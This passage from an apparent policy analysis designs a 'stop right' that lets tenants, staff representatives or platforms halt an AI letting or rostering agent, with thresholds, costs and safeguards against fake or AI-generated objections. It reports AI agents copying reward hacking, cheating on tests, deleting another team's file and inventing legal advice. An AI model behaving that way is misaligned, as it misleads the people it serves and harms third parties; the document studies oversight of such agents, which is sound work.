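If a request halts only the tenant's own case, each case loses two hours a year on average, about 0.02% of the time. At a typical moment, one of the 5,000 cases is on hold. If a fifth of the requests are disputed, go to the adjudicator and stay on hold for another day, the share of time lost rises to 0.05%.

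The company pays for these pauses. In the earlier example, a stopped notice cost the landlord $200 a day, or about $33 for four hours. If every mistaken stop cost that much, and a responder earning $40 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, the total would be about $108,000 a year, or $22 per tenant. At $10,000 of damage per wrongful eviction, preventing 11 a year would offset that cost. The estimate overstates the cost of delays, because most stops would hold up a rent reminder rather than a notice to quit, but it omits the cost of keeping a responder on call at night.

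### A second level for faults that hit everyone

Stopping cases one at a time works badly when the agent makes the same mistake in many cases. Suppose a software update makes the agent wrongly charge late fees to about 100 tenants a day, and 10% of them object.

The scheme therefore has a second level. When five tenants object to the same type of action on the same day, the agent stops doing that type of action for everyone. Employees can still do urgent work of that type by hand after checking each case. If the five objections have no common cause, the agent resumes as soon as the responder has answered them. If they share a cause, it resumes only after someone who doesn't run the agent has found the cause and tested the repair on the objecting tenants' cases.

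With 20 types of action, each type receives a mistaken request about once in three days. Across all 20 types, five mistaken requests for the same type arrive on one day about once in 4.6 years. The late-fee fault produces an average of ten objections a day, and the chance of at least five on a given day is 97%. The table shows how much these results change with the threshold and the share of wronged tenants who object.

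| Objections needed in a day | How often mistakes alone halt a type | Fault halted on the first day if 10% object | Fault halted on the first day if 2% object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every 10 days | 99.7% | 32% |
| 4 | Every 4 months | 99% | 14% |
| 5 | Every 4.6 years | 97% | 5% |
| 6 | Every 80 years | 93% | 2% |

These figures assume that mistaken requests are spread evenly over the 20 types, and in practice they wouldn't be. If half of them concerned rent reminders, five or more would arrive by chance on about one day in four, halting the reminders each time. Raising the threshold to 11 for that type would reduce false halts to about one every three years. A fault in the reminders as big as the late-fee one would still halt them on the first day 78% of the time, partly because mistaken requests also count towards the 11.

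So each type needs its own threshold, based on the number of objections in the log. The adjudicator should set it, since a company could choose a threshold that is too high, such as 500.

Counting by calendar day also has a drawback, since four objections late one evening and four more after midnight would not halt anything. A rolling 24-hour count would catch them, but random mistakes would halt some type of action roughly once a year, about five times as often as under a calendar-day count.

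### Campaigns and false names

Five people are 0.1% of the tenants. A few friends who want to stop the company from evicting anyone could agree to object on the same morning, and the formulas for independent mistakes wouldn't apply to them.

The friends' power is limited because a tenant can object only to an action in her own case, and each action counts once. If 50 tenants currently have a notice to quit, they can cause at most ten halts. At four hours each, those halts would stop the agent from issuing new notices for 40 hours, which is inconvenient but does not give the tenants a veto. If their objections turn out to be right, a tenants' group that organised them has used the second level as intended.

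False names would be more serious, because one person could then pose as all five. An air-quality regulator in Southern California ran into this problem when it proposed new rules. It received more than 20,000 comments against them, and its board then voted the rules down 7 to 5, Canary Media reports. A consultant with industry ties had hired a software firm to deliver the emails. According to Planning, the regulator asked about 175 of the supposed senders whether the comments were theirs. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages, GovTech reports.

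Five replies can't show how many of the 20,000 were fake, and the regulator didn't reach a conclusion. For a stop right, this means identities should be checked before objections are counted. The letting company can do this more easily than a regulator covering 17 million residents, because it knows who its tenants are. It can send each tenancy a code at the start of the lease, by post as well as by phone, and count one objection per code. A tenant who loses the code can call or visit the office. The adjudicator should also be able to accept objections, because otherwise the company could defeat the scheme by disputing tenants' codes.

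### Requests written by other agents

Many tenants will let an AI system write the objection, and some will let it decide when to object. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than the year before, and attributes the increase partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people. If mistaken requests to the letting company rose by the same proportion, random false halts of a type would happen about every seven or eight months instead of every 4.6 years. The second level is sensitive to volume because five mistaken requests must coincide to trigger it, and each becomes more likely as volume rises.

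The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints against British letting agents, is receiving over 50% more of them than in the same period last year. Its head, Lesley Horton, says in The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman* that inaccurate and repetitive material makes the relevant evidence harder to find, but she won't require people to disclose that they used AI.

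That seems right for stop rights too. A ban on AI-written requests would be almost impossible to enforce, and it would hurt the people who need help most. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service notes that AI may be particularly useful to vulnerable people and those who have difficulty writing a complaint. Ombudsman Western Australia tells agencies that it doesn't matter whether someone used AI if the agency can understand the problem, and that if it can't, it should ask the person to explain in their own words. A form with space for one disputed fact and a receipt would also discourage six-page legal arguments.

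The number of objections needs a limit, though, because software could send unfounded ones in bulk, as it did with false takedown notices. A tenant can have only one open objection per type of action. After a certain number of her objections are rejected in a year, further ones become review triggers, which a person still looks at urgently while the agent carries on. Notices to quit and court filings are exempt because too much is at stake for the tenant.

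The limit has to be high enough to spare people who are merely confused. If each tenant averages one mistaken request every two years, about 72 of the 5,000 tenants would make three or more in a year by chance, and fewer than one would make five or more. Five is a reasonable limit, and unlike a fee, it doesn't cost poor tenants money.

Limits on each tenant don't help when many assistants make the same mistake. *Be cautious when using AI to understand tenancy law* (2025), from Queensland's tenancy regulator, the RTA, gives an example of an AI system that invented most of its answer about the offences that apply to tenants. Suppose 1,000 of the company's tenants use the same assistant, and an update leads it to tell 1% of them on the same day that their late fee is unlawful. Those ten tenants object, as many as would object to a real fault. Their codes are genuine and they are being honest,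 and the agent stops charging late fees to everyone. Only the responder can distinguish these objections from ones caused by a real fault, by comparing them with the lease.

Assistants may also copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested in 17 experiments with six leading models whether AI agents copy teammates who cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. Vaid's agents shared a record of their work, which tenants' assistants normally don't. But if assistants did share tips about delaying rent demands, rejecting the first bad objection might not discourage the rest.

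The same finding also means that a letting company with several agents can't assume one will catch another's mistakes, particularly if they read each other's files.

### Tenants who never notice

A tenant can object only if she sees that something is wrong. She will notice an order to leave, but she may pay an extra $15 a month for years without reading the statement. In the last column of the table, where 2% of wronged tenants object, the threshold of five objections has only a one-in-nineteen chance of halting the late-fee fault on any given day. On average, the fault would run for almost three weeks and affect about 1,900 tenants before it was halted.

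Even people who object often don't take their complaint further. The *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025* found that 94% of private renters who complained and were unhappy with the answer contacted no other organisation. An adjudicator who waits for appeals will therefore see only a small part of the responder's mistakes.

The company can make up for some of this by checking its own work. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 rent statements a day and 100 of them contain the wrong fee. An employee who compares 20 randomly chosen statements with the ledger has an 88% chance of finding at least one error, even if no tenant complains. This would take perhaps two hours a day, and the company could do it without any stop right. But the company can't check facts missing from the ledger, such as an unrecorded payment, and tenants know those facts best.

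### How much depends on the model

The number of faults may vary greatly with the model behind the agent. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

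The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar scores therefore means little, but the nearly eightyfold gap between the first and last models is meaningful.

However, agents that cheat on tests don't necessarily harm third parties, and an agent that never cheats can still wrong a tenant by misreading a ledger. In one of Gray Swan's examples, which is closer to the tenant's problem, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of user reports, suggests that most misbehaviour does limited damage. Of 3,607 incidents, 40.7% did no real damage and 3.4% did severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and the users who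 made them may not know what happened to anyone else.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the letting agent takes 1,000 actions a day and that the share of those actions that wrong a tenant is a hundredth of the model's cheating rate. The company would wrong about one tenant every 12 days with the best model and about six a day with the worst. If 10% of the wronged tenants objected, the responder would see a justified request about once every four months with the best model and about four times a week with the worst.

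Only about 8% of stops would be justified with the worst model, and about 0.1% with the best. When justified requests come four months apart, the responder may get bored and stop reading requests properly. To save money on a good agent's responder, the company might do better to allow a day to answer objections to reminders and keep the four-hour limit for notices.

### Tasks that should carry on

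Neither level of the stop right applies to repairs. English social landlords generally aim to complete emergency repairs within 24 hours, and the typical landlord does so in 95.3% of cases, according to figures published by Babergh District Council. A four-hour halt would use up a sixth of those 24 hours, and a leaking ceiling could keep leaking throughout.

Halting slower repairs can also be dangerous. The median landlord had 8.3 significant damp and mould hazards per 1,000 homes, according to Housing Management & Maintenance's *Housemark data reveals sharp rise in emergency hazard recording* (2026). At that rate, the letting company would have about 42 such hazards. If five tenants annoyed with the same plumber could halt everyone's repairs, they might delay work on the mould in another tenant's bedroom.

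For repairs, gas safety checks and flood or fire warnings, tenants therefore get a review trigger. The order goes ahead, and a person looks at the objection within an hour. A tenant can still refuse to let a plumber in, but that is a decision about her own home and doesn't need a scheme. The review trigger also covers repairs that the agent should have ordered and didn't, where a stop would be useless, as it would have been in Martha Mills's case.

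A tenant may, however, stop some payments immediately, such as a deposit. Sending a deposit to the wrong account is hard to undo, and waiting four hours rarely hurts anyone.

### A rostering agent and a stranger's agent

A hospital that lets an agent assign shifts to 5,000 employees has a different problem, because one person's shift affects everybody else's. If a nurse could cancel only her own double shift, she might leave a ward short of staff, or she might be too afraid of her manager to cancel it. Here a safety representative should hold the right to freeze the whole rota if it puts someone in serious and immediate danger.

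This stop right is workable because so few people hold it. If 50 representatives each make one mistaken stop every two years and each stop lasts a day, the rota is frozen about 7% of the time. If 5,000 tenants made mistaken stops at the same rate, each lasting four hours, the letting agent would be halted 68% of the time. During a freeze, the last rota that a manager approved stays in force, so the wards still have nurses. An employer that disagrees with a stop can call an inspector.

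The hardest case is an unknown agent on the open internet, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Since the operator may be impossible to find, the platform where the agent has its account must act for the person affected. Agent identifiers would help the platform pass that person's objection to the operator, but the platform shouldn't have to wait for a reply.

The main obstacle is the volume of requests. If a platform had 100 million users and they made mistaken requests as often as the tenants did, it would receive about 137,000 a day. At 15 minutes each, answering them would take more than 4,000 people working full time. The first step therefore has to be automatic and narrow enough that a mistake does little harm. It would stop the agent from messaging the person who objects or mentioning her in new posts. Hiding a published post is a bigger step, so a staff member should decide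 on it within a day or so, after giving the operator a chance to respond.

A threshold of five objections is useless here, because the platform doesn't know how many people are behind five accounts. It has to judge the evidence instead, for example by checking whether the same agent sent the same attack to several people. When it suspends an agent, it should keep the agent's files as evidence.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

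Receiving no requests would be the worst sign, although the company might want to advertise it as a success. Even if tenants used the button only as often as English social landlords record complaints, 5,000 tenants would send about 22 requests a month, so a month without any can't be luck. Either tenants don't know about the right, or they are afraid to use it, or the button doesn't work. The company can check the button by sending a test objection every week. It would need an anonymous survey to find out whether tenants know about the right and whether they are afraid to use it. The survey would also show whether staff fail to record objections. The gap between 53.5 and 261 complaints per 1,000 homes suggests that some landlords fail to record complaints.

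A low share of upheld requests is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the agent is good, that tenants are careless or that the responder rejects valid objections. The share can also fall without anyone behaving worse. According to CustomerSure, a software vendor, the English housing provider Beyond Housing has been getting more complaints and upholding fewer of them since people began using AI to write them.

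To find out which explanation is correct, the adjudicator can re-examine a random sample of 50 rejected requests each quarter, whether or not the tenants appealed. If more than five were valid, the responder is at fault. Appeals alone would be a biased sample. The Housing Ombudsman (2025), which rules on complaints against social landlords in England, upheld at least 75% of complaints against 120 landlords, but tenants who persist that far probably have stronger cases than those who give up.

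Slow answers are easy to measure. The log should give the share of requests still unanswered after four hours and the longest wait, since an average can hide one tenant who waited through a holiday weekend. Fast answers don't prove that the scheme works, because a responder under pressure to meet a deadline can always do so by saying no. Housing Today reports that the median social landlord now resolves 97% to 98% of complaints on time, up from about 84% before a stricter code took effect in 2024. Yet only 37% of the tenants who complained were satisfied with how their landlord handled the complaint.

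Housemark, which collected those figures, suspects that landlords have become better at processing complaints than at learning from them. The log can show whether this is happening if it records the cause of every upheld stop and the date the company says it fixed that cause. Suppose 40 stops are upheld in a year and 15 of them have a cause that the company had already marked as fixed. Tenants have then found the same faults twice, so the adjudicator should require an outside test before letting the agent resume that type of action.
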